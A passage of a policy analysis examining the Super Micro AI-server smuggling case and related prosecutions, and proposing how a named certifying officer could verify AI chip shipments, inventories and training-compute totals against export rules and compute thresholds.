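Sun first pleaded not guilty but changed his plea on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The fourth was obstruction of justice, according to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* (2026). That count may relate to the December inspection. The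 court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). He could testify against Liaw before then, though it is unclear whether he has agreed to.

Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the smuggling happened broadly as prosecutors describe. It is weaker evidence that Liaw and Chang removed the holds, because Sun was a contractor and that claim concerns what two senior employees did inside the company. Neither man has admitted it, and no court has tested it.

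Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and is free on a $5 million bond. The court set his trial for 2 November 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*), then in June moved it to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Liaw's lawyer had disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed the company, and argued that its response could produce documents that would help the defence. Those documents might also show who lifted the holds, and on what grounds. Chang has not appeared in court.

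Super Micro is not a defendant. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, this is unusual because large export cases normally end in a settlement or a corporate guilty plea, without an executive in custody. In a letter from its chief executive, Charles Liang, the company described itself as the victim of schemes that deceived both its compliance team and federal authorities (Supermicro, 2026).

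In August 2026 the company said that a board-led investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had resigned from the board in March. The company gave few details but said it had dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission has also subpoenaed the company for documents about customers, including the one in the indictment.

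Super Micro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. BIS said that the company's senior director of strategic sales had known, or had reason to know, of the embargo. The company paid about $455,000 in penalties to three agencies. After the exports, but before the government brought charges, it set up an in-house export control programme. The programme that Liaw and Chang allegedly got round was therefore probably about twenty years old.

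### What an irrevocable hold might have stopped

An empowered official's power to refuse to sign a licence application would have been almost useless here, because there was probably no application. The sale to Company-1 probably didn't need a licence at the time, although this depends on the company's country, which prosecutors have not named. The defendants also had every reason not to apply for a licence to export to China.

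If Super Micro had given one compliance officer an irrevocable hold, meaning one that only she could lift regardless of what a director or the chief executive wanted, it might have stopped the shipments. That depends on how Liaw and Chang got the holds removed, which public accounts of the indictment don't explain.

They may have relied on rank. Liaw had co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and owned 2.6 per cent of it, according to *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026). A mid-level compliance employee would find it hard to tell him that his largest orders must wait. If Liaw or Chang ordered someone to release the goods, an irrevocable hold would have stopped the shipment, as long as the officer stood firm.

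But the defendants may have persuaded the compliance team that Company-1 was genuine. The Justice Department says they and Company-1's executives prepared false records so that Super Micro would approve the servers internally. An officer who believed the records would have lifted the hold herself, so barring others from overriding it would have made no difference. The two explanations could both be true, because a weak document is more convincing when a founder vouches for it.

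The case for an irrevocable hold is strongest for the months before May 2025. By then only the friendly auditor had audited Company-1, and the stricter audit came three months after the $510 million in servers had shipped. An officer could have refused to release any more servers until someone she trusted had counted the ones Company-1 already had. Liaw could have complained about the deadline, but he couldn't have shipped the servers while the hold was in place. The choice of auditor would also have mattered a great deal, and an empowered official's right to inquire arguably lets her reject an inspector the sales side has picked.

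The officer would still have needed protection from Liaw. A director who cannot lift a hold can try to replace the person who placed it, much as ITT's managers cut off their licence manager's access to the general manager. Requiring board consent to remove her would have helped less than usual, since Liaw was on the board and had known the chief executive for more than thirty years.

Awkwardly for the ITAR model, Liaw himself could have been an empowered official. If Super Micro had been an arms exporter, it could have appointed him because he was a US citizen in senior management, even though he ran business development. Chang and Sun would have been harder to appoint, because both are citizens of Taiwan and Sun was a contractor.

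### What could have fooled an independent officer too

Even an honest officer with full control of the warehouse would have had to rely on documents. The defendants and Company-1 used encrypted messaging apps, so she would not have seen their conversations. She would have received a purchase order, a statement that Company-1 was the end user, and a lease for a data centre of the right size.

She could have checked some of this from her desk. Calling the landlord might have exposed a false lease, if the landlord was real and honest. She could also have asked how Company-1 was paying for so much equipment and who its own customers were, though people willing to build thousands of replica servers would probably have been willing to invent customers too.

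It is hard to tell how convincing the dummies were. The August audit was a poor test, because the compliance employee allegedly wasn't there. The December inspection was a better test, because a BIS officer does not answer to Super Micro or have a stake in its sales. Liang's letter says that the schemes deceived federal authorities, but the Justice Department says only that the defendants staged the dummies "in an attempt" to pass the inspection. Prosecutors filed charges about three months later, so any deception of the officer was brief.

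An inspector who only counted boxes and read their labels could well have missed the fraud, while one who opened a few boxes at random and switched on the servers would have had a very good chance of catching it. Catching the fraud depends more on the inspector's method than on her independence, and a careful but less independent employee might have done better in those warehouses than an independent officer who only counted.

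A lawyer named Rybicki told Fortune (2026) that the scheme was fairly sophisticated and that the compliance function had apparently not detected it. That seems a little unfair to the compliance team. Prosecutors say its members were suspicious enough to hold shipments and order two audits. They apparently lacked the power to keep holding the goods until they had good answers, and at least one of the people they relied on for those answers was not really looking for them.

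A personal certification might have helped with the second problem. If the employee at the August audit had needed to sign a statement that he had inspected 2,107 working servers, he would have had a strong reason to go to the warehouse. He might still have signed without going, but prosecutors could then have charged him with making a specific false statement.

Fear of prison does not seem to have stopped Liaw, if the allegations are true. When a broker sent him a government press release about new arrests for chip smuggling in August 2025, he allegedly replied with sobbing-face emojis and carried on. But the case is weak evidence about how personal liability would affect compliance officers, because Liaw was trying to win sales and they normally gain much less from a deal.

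By August 2025, the useful decision was whether to accept Company-1's next order, because even a perfect inspection could not have recovered the servers that had left in the spring.

### The defendants in other chip cases

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people with illegally exporting servers that contained Nvidia's B300 chips, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) puts the number at eight. The defendants include an Nvidia manager and two people who worked for Super Micro.

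Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold B300 servers only to buyers on an approved list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relies on a report by the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes. Each buyer had to sign an agreement not to resell the servers to sanctioned parties, and an order for eight or more required an on-site inspection by representatives of both companies. A server trader called Flying Tiger Tech got onto the approved list and ordered 130 servers, which it said it would install in Taiwan. It placed the order through a Super Micro distributor, Albatron Technology, and reportedly faced less scrutiny from Super Micro as a result.

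Seventy-four of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors identify the Nvidia manager only by the surname Chang (he is not Super Micro's Steven Chang) and call him the "key figure" responsible for authorising the release of the chips. They want the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others.

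These are also allegations. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve them, and Super Micro said its cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees. But if prosecutors are right about the Nvidia manager, the man with the authority to release the chips was part of the scheme. An irrevocable hold would then have achieved nothing, and protecting his authority from interference by sales staff would have made him more useful to the smugglers.

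Messages published by the Department of Justice in an American case show the deception from the buyer's side. In June 2023 three defendants, Zheng, Kelly and English, were writing in a group chat called "GPU Partnership". Kelly explained that "they", apparently the chip supplier, wanted more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. A compliance officer at the supplier would have asked the right questions and received false answers. According to Constantin, American prosecutors also charged a Californian man in the autumn of 2026 with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

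| Defendants | Position | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Wally Liaw | Co-founder, director and head of business development at Super Micro | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in March 2027 |
| Steven Chang | General manager or sales manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | Has not appeared in court |
| Willy Sun | Outside contractor and broker | Pleaded guilty; sentencing due in September 2027 |
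| Zheng, Kelly and English | Would-be chip buyers, one with a company of his own | Charged |
| Californian man in the $300 million case | Not clear | Charged |
| Chang, of Nvidia | Manager who allegedly authorised the chips' release | Indicted in Taiwan |
| Two former Super Micro employees | Not clear | Indicted in Taiwan |
| Six others in Taiwan, on AP's count | Include senior managers of Taiwanese firms | Indicted in Taiwan |

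That makes 16 defendants, and the reports describe none of them as a compliance officer. Nvidia's Chang comes closest, since he had a say in whether chips could leave, but he may have been a sales or operations manager whose approval the process required. Most of the others whose roles are clear arranged sales or purchases.

The pattern could mean that compliance staff are mostly honest and that smugglers work around them. It may also arise because prosecutors can more easily build cases against people who discuss a crime in text messages than against someone who failed to look inside a box. The March indictment did not charge Super Micro's friendly auditor or the employee who allegedly missed the August inspection. Either may have been lazy or gullible rather than corrupt, and nothing public indicates that the company made them certify in their own names that the servers were there.

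## Adapting the role to AI chips and compute

A certifying officer for AI chips would be a named person who certifies where a company's chips have gone, or how much computing somebody has done with them, and who can refuse to certify. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for such a post. Avellar and Grunewald come closest. They would have exporters attest to their customers' ownership, and they consider whether BIS, an accredited auditor or the exporter's own staff should do each check, but they do not give any one employee the right to refuse. Recent bills in Congress on the most powerful AI models rely on private verifiers or government evaluators instead. Any account of how an ITAR-style officer would work at a chip seller, a cloud provider or an AI developer is therefore mostly inferred from the arms trade.

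### The parts of the role

The ITAR require the official to work for the applicant, which is simple when one company makes a weapon and sells it abroad. But of the companies that handle the 100 servers bound for Malaysia, only the American distributor exports anything, so a rule copied from the ITAR would require only the distributor to appoint an officer. It would be better to put the duty on any company that makes a statement BIS relies on. The operator of the Malaysian data centre would then appoint someone to certify its inventory. That officer would probably be Malaysian. The ITAR set a precedent by letting a foreign broker appoint a foreign person, though a foreign officer would be harder for American prosecutors to prosecute.

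Her appointment letter would have to do more than authorise her signature, which is all the arms version needs to do. It should list the sites and transactions she covers and require the warehouse, or the people who allocate computing capacity, to obey her holds. The company could also send BIS a copy and notify it when she leaves. BIS could then ask her why she left if she had lasted only seven weeks, as ITT's licence manager did.

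Besides export law, an empowered official for AI chips and compute would need to know how to trace ownership through shell companies before certifying a shipment, and how to tell whether an engineer's figures are plausible before certifying a training run. Few people are good at both, so a company could appoint a different official for each task, or let one official rely on specialists who sign for their own part.

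An empowered official may ask about any aspect of a proposed export, but she cannot compel other companies to answer, and they hold most of the information a chip seller needs. Sales contracts would have to require the reseller to hand over delivery records and the data centre to hand over inventory logs. For cloud customers, the right to inquire should probably be narrower than in the arms trade, since a drug company that rents chips, for example, will not want the provider's compliance staff reading its code. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would count the chip-hours each customer uses without looking at its data or code.

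Many chip sales need no licence, so an empowered official's refusal to sign would stop them only if the rule required her signature before the goods were released. Her refusals should go in a log that BIS can read, so that the company could not quietly ask a second officer to sign. She would also need a legal remedy if the company punished her for refusing, which § 120.67 does not provide. Congress would probably have to enact one, because an agency cannot normally use a regulation to create a right to sue.

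Liability would need the least new law, since the EAR already prohibit false statements to BIS. The main change would be that investigators would know who made each statement. But civil liability under the export rules does not always require fault, which is harsh on an official who vouches for facts she can't check. It would be fairer to penalise her only for statements she knew were false and for skipping checks that BIS had specified, and to leave any other penalty with the company.

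### Four statements to keep apart

A certificate that a company's chips are "compliant" would be almost useless because it would mix the officer's own observations with promises from strangers. She could be asked to vouch for at least four facts, and her position is different for each.

| Statement | What the officer can see | What others must tell her | What she could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| These chips went to this buyer | The order, any licence, the boxes and the serial numbers | Who owns the buyer and what it will do with the chips | Release from the warehouse |
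| These chips were at this site on this date | The racks, the equipment database and a sample of working chips | Where any missing chips went | Removal of chips from the site, or the next delivery |
| This customer had this much computing power | Numbers of chips, hours of use and power draw | The customer's owners and purpose, and what it rents elsewhere | A large new allocation |
| This training run took this many operations | Job logs and numbers of chips | The utilisation figure, and any runs on other companies' machines | The start of the run, or an extension |

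The shipment is the easiest to certify. Following the steps that Avellar and Grunewald set out for document checks, the officer would compare the purchase order, the invoice, any licence and the electronic export filing, and hold the servers until the parties, quantities and destination matched. Afterwards she would check the carrier's tracking data and the air waybill against the warehouse receipt at the destination. If she finds a mismatch then, she can't hold the servers that have left, but she can hold the next lot. Her certificate should distinguish what she checked herself, such as the serial numbers, from what the buyer told her, such as that the chips are for its own data centre.

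An inventory is harder, because it goes out of date. Suppose the Malaysian data centre should have 800 H100s and 80 are missing. If the officer asks to see 30 chips chosen at random by serial number, she has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only eight are missing, her chance falls to about 26 per cent, so she needs to state her sample size. People can also forge serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using them as a first screen, then having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically.

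Chips also leave a site for legitimate reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, and an officer who certified its inventory annually should be able to say what happened to each chip it replaced.

A dispute in Congress in December 2026 shows why a certificate's wording matters. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to a company called Megaspeed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether he had, and afterwards accused him of lying to Congress. Huang said he had been unaware that anyone was diverting chips to China through Megaspeed. The phrase "counted every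 one" is a poor basis for settling the argument, because counting boxes as they leave a warehouse is very different from counting working chips in a rack. A proper certificate would have to give the method, place and date of the count.

To bill its customers, a cloud provider already collects much of the information its officer would need. Ansari mentions chip-hours, the type of AI chip, how the chips are connected, and their power draw. Software can use such data to guess whether a customer is training an AI model, and researchers have done this with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who were trying to disguise their work, and it is less accurate when a customer splits the training among providers. The officer could therefore certify how many chips a customer had, but not what the customer wanted them for.

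The November 2026 rule on remote access suits this kind of statement fairly well, because its limit of 12 million TPP is based on capacity. Three customers with Chinese parent companies that each rented 300 H100s would have about 14 million TPP between them. If the limit applies to such customers together, as it seems to, the officer has to identify each customer's parent company, keep a running total, and refuse the third customer.

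The biggest problem with training runs is making sure the officer knows about all of them. A developer that rents its chips will have bills from the provider, which has little reason to omit billable hours. But the officer may never hear of a run on somebody else's machines. Ansari notes that the EU's compute rules and the former American ones relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check that the figures were accurate or that a developer had disclosed every run.

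### What could replace a shipment hold

An officer can hold a shipment of servers before it leaves the warehouse, but customers use computing power continuously and have already benefited by the time she reads a quarterly log. The best substitute for a hold is probably to require her approval before a customer or a research team gets a large block of chips. She would approve a quantity and an end date, such as 10,000 accelerators for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. The job-scheduling software would refuse new work once the chip-hours were used up or the end date passed.

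The approval should lapse unless she renews it, and a hold on goods should not expire, because nothing should go ahead if nobody answers.

Setting warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, as Egan and Heim suggest, would help in the meantime. If the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each accelerator can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but runs at 40 per cent of that speed, a customer reaches the threshold after about 69 million chip-hours. A provider that set its warning at half the threshold would learn of a customer using 10,000 accelerators after about 145 days, which leaves months to ask questions. A customer could avoid an early warning by splitting its work equally between two providers, because each would get the warning only when the customer's total reached the threshold. Catching this would require adding the two providers' figures together, which no single company's officer can do.

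The officer could also stop a run that had already started. Developers save their progress regularly, so a pause need not destroy the work, but it leaves the machines idle. At $2 a chip-hour, pausing 10,000 accelerators for a day would waste $480,000. An officer who expects to be blamed for that will find it much easier to refuse a run before it begins than to stop it midway.

Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce the limit themselves. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, each chip would have a "usage allowance" that shrank with every computation. About 10,000 security blocks would guard the allowance, taking up less than 1 per cent of the area of an H100 in total. Another proposal would have the chip halt after a fixed number of operations. But nobody has built a working prototype of this kind of on-chip control. One estimate is that development would take 18 months to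 four years, and that it would take four more years for enough data centres to have the chips. The H100 can already count its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Until chips have trustworthy meters, the officer has to rely on a calculation:

Total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

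Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100 per cent because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second (roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers), would do about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would do about 3.1 × 10²⁵.

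| Utilisation | 10,000 accelerators, 90 days | 30,000 accelerators, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 7.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 11.7 × 10²⁵ |

For the smaller cluster, the choice among these utilisation figures makes no legal difference. All three totals are above 10²⁵, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. They are all below 10²⁶, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version of the bill. (Trahan has since revised it.)

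With 30,000 accelerators, the total is just under 10²⁶ at 40 per cent and over it at 50, so the choice of percentage determines whether the rules apply. A developer could avoid them without hiding any chips if an engineer picked the lower figure, and an officer who signed for the total alone might never notice.

Even an honest calculation can get the figure wrong in several ways. Monitoring software often reports utilisation as the share of time a chip was doing anything at all, which might be 98 per cent. Using that number would raise the total from 3.1 × 10²⁵ to 7.6 × 10²⁵. Some engineers count only the operations the model mathematically requires, while others include those the chips repeat to save memory. The peak speed is also ambiguous, since an H100 can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the cluster was down for nine of the 90 days, the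 active time falls by a tenth. But if the engineers averaged utilisation over all 90 days, the average already includes the outage, and subtracting it again would make the total too low.

The officer should therefore certify the inputs as well as the result, so that anyone who doubts the result can see which input to dispute. For the smaller cluster, she might state that the developer used 10,000 accelerators of a named type between two dates, that she assumed a 16-bit peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each, and that the training logs gave an average utilisation of 40 per cent, including outages. She would add that utilisation could plausibly be between 30 and 50 per cent and give the total at each end of that range.

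She should also list the runs she has included. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have counted later substantial modifications of a model together with its original training. A developer at 9.3 × 10²⁵ would therefore reach the threshold with a modification that took another 0.7 × 10²⁵.

Electricity use provides a rough check on the number of chips reported. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them would use at most about 15 million kilowatt-hours in 90 days, not counting cooling and other equipment. A bill for 45 million would suggest that many chips had gone unreported. Ansari warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives an error rate for detecting training this way. An unusual bill would therefore be a good reason to ask questions, but weak proof that a certificate was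 false.

### An employee, an auditor or a government evaluator

The person who signs does not have to be an employee. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the very largest developers to retain a private verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, with access to unredacted records at any time. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain that the evaluators would test models before the company released them or used them internally.

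Both bills are about how dangerous a model is, not where a company's chips are, so applying either design to chips or compute is a further inference. However, the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs presumably include compute, so somebody would have to measure it.

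| | Employee | Accredited auditor | Government evaluator in the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Constant, including office gossip | Records and visits, often after the event | Constant if the law grants it, though colleagues may be guarded |
| Independence | Low, since the company pays her salary | Moderate, since the company usually pays the fee | High on paper |
| Cost | Modest, and the company pays | Higher, and BIS must first build an accreditation system | High, and the public pays |
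| Main route to capture | Pressure from managers | Fear of losing the client | Friendships at work and hopes of a better-paid job there |
| Power to stop something | Immediate, if the company or the law grants it | Usually only a report | Depends on the law |

An employee has a great advantage over an auditor because she hears what her colleagues say. An auditor with access to every record still has to know which one to ask for, while an employee may be in the room when a salesman boasts about a new customer and can stop the shipment that afternoon.

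The auditor's weakness is that the company it audits may be paying it. Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a second-hand account of Politico's story. The condition would rule out a bonus for a clean report, but the company could still hire a more agreeable evaluator the next year. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had GAO report annually on how independent the verifiers were from the industry. Those reports might expose companies that switched evaluators to get better results, but letting the Commerce Department choose the verifier would do more to prevent it.

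A government evaluator does not depend on the company for money. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. But it also warns about staffing, in response to a proposal that would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release and let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Evaluators who could stop a training run would face the same problem if their approval became automatic whenever they fell behind.

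The argument that there are only five labs to cover supports government evaluators for the largest training runs, but not for chip shipments, because the government could not put an evaluator inside every small reseller. For shipments, the best choice seems to be an employee with the power to stop them, with an auditor repeating a sample of her checks. Auditors could also handle inventories and cloud records, which change more slowly than the goods in a loading bay. Even at a lab with a government evaluator, a named employee who must answer the evaluator's questions would be useful, since otherwise everyone can say that someone else keeps the logs.

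The SAFE AI Act will not bring about any of this soon, because it is still a draft with one Republican backer and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) emphasises civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, neither of which requires a certifying officer.

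Six companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, have voluntarily agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The audits have no completion deadline and will cover model safety rather than the location of chips. Still, these companies will soon have some of the people they would need if BIS asked them to certify compute.

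### The officer as scapegoat

A company could use the post to protect everyone else. It could appoint someone junior, give her more paperwork than she can properly review, and point to her signature when servers are found to have been diverted to Shenzhen. Haider was the only defendant in the MoneyGram suit. An executive might even be safer than before the post existed, because he could say he had relied in good faith on her approval.

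Experience in the arms trade is only slightly reassuring. The State Department rarely penalizes the officials who sign, so an officer probably has less to fear from the government than from her employer.

Some rules would make it harder for a company to shift blame onto the officer who signs the certificates. Her certificate should not reduce the company's liability. Anyone who overrules her should have to sign a certificate giving their reasons, and most executives would think hard before doing that. The company could also report how many certificates each officer signs. If she clears 300 shipments in an eight-hour day, she has about a minute and a half for each, and the company should be held responsible for whatever she misses.

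A company could follow all these rules and still lay off the compliance specialist in its next round of redundancies. Unless Congress gives her a real remedy for retaliation, it would be fairer to make a board member personally liable, as Germany does, and let the specialist do the checking without that liability. The board member can at least hire more staff. But the specialist would have less reason to refuse a doubtful shipment, so this is a second-best solution.

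### Lies from superiors and colleagues

An honest officer may also sign a false certificate because people above her have lied, as prosecutors say happened to the compliance team at Super Micro. Making her liable doesn't prevent this, because she has done nothing wrong, so the people who supply the facts have to be liable too. The salesman who met the buyer could sign a statement that he has told her everything he knows about where the chips are going, and so could any executive who pressed for their release. Auditors already collect similar letters from managers before approving a company's accounts.

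Someone willing to lie in a meeting may well lie in a letter too. But he could no longer claim that nobody had asked him, and prosecutors could show a jury a specific false statement.

The officer should also get some facts, such as the carrier's tracking data or a cryptographic reply from the chip, from outside the company, because it is easier for a founder to pressure a colleague than an airline. Outside evidence wouldn't stop a careful fraud, and Avellar and Grunewald think document checks on their own would work only against people of low or moderate sophistication.

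### Resellers abroad

The officer at the American distributor has little power over the reseller in Kuala Lumpur once the reseller has the servers. Avellar and Grunewald think it is impractical to track documents through the whole network of foreign resellers. They would use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers, which would give smugglers a good reason to buy indirectly.

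The distributor has some influence over a reseller, because the reseller usually wants more chips. The distributor could deliver 25 of the 100 servers and hold the rest until somebody it trusts has confirmed that the 200 chips in them are running in Malaysia. A dishonest reseller could then steal only 25 servers instead of 100, unless it waited until after the inspection to move them. The delay would also affect honest customers, so staged delivery makes most sense for a new buyer or one whose orders are growing unusually fast.

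BIS could also require a reseller to appoint its own certifying officer before it bought any chips. That might improve a careless firm, but a firm that exists to smuggle would appoint someone involved in the scheme.

Random return requests avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's honesty. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would pick a serial number and give the chip's owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. BIS would lend the owner a spare in the meantime. An owner whose chip was in Shenzhen could not easily comply. The objection about foreign resellers is therefore largely right. Personal certification works best at companies with something to lose, and the government needs physical checks for the others.

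### Use under an international agreement

Avellar and Grunewald think their methods could also help governments monitor a future AI agreement, and that export controls would be a good place to try them first. Ansari is more cautious, because the technical tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips, are also the furthest from being ready. Neither paper proposes a role for named company officers.

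Such officers would probably be of limited use, because the threat of punishment makes an officer honest only if her own government wants the truth. If a government secretly ran a banned training project, it would punish an officer who reported it and protect one who lied. Other countries would know this, so they would not accept her signature as proof.

Her certificate could still give foreign inspectors a list of chips and sites to test. But inspectors who look only at what a country has declared can miss everything else. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Ansari mentions that remote infrared images could reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. A certifying officer could not identify such a data centre,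 because nobody would have told her about it.
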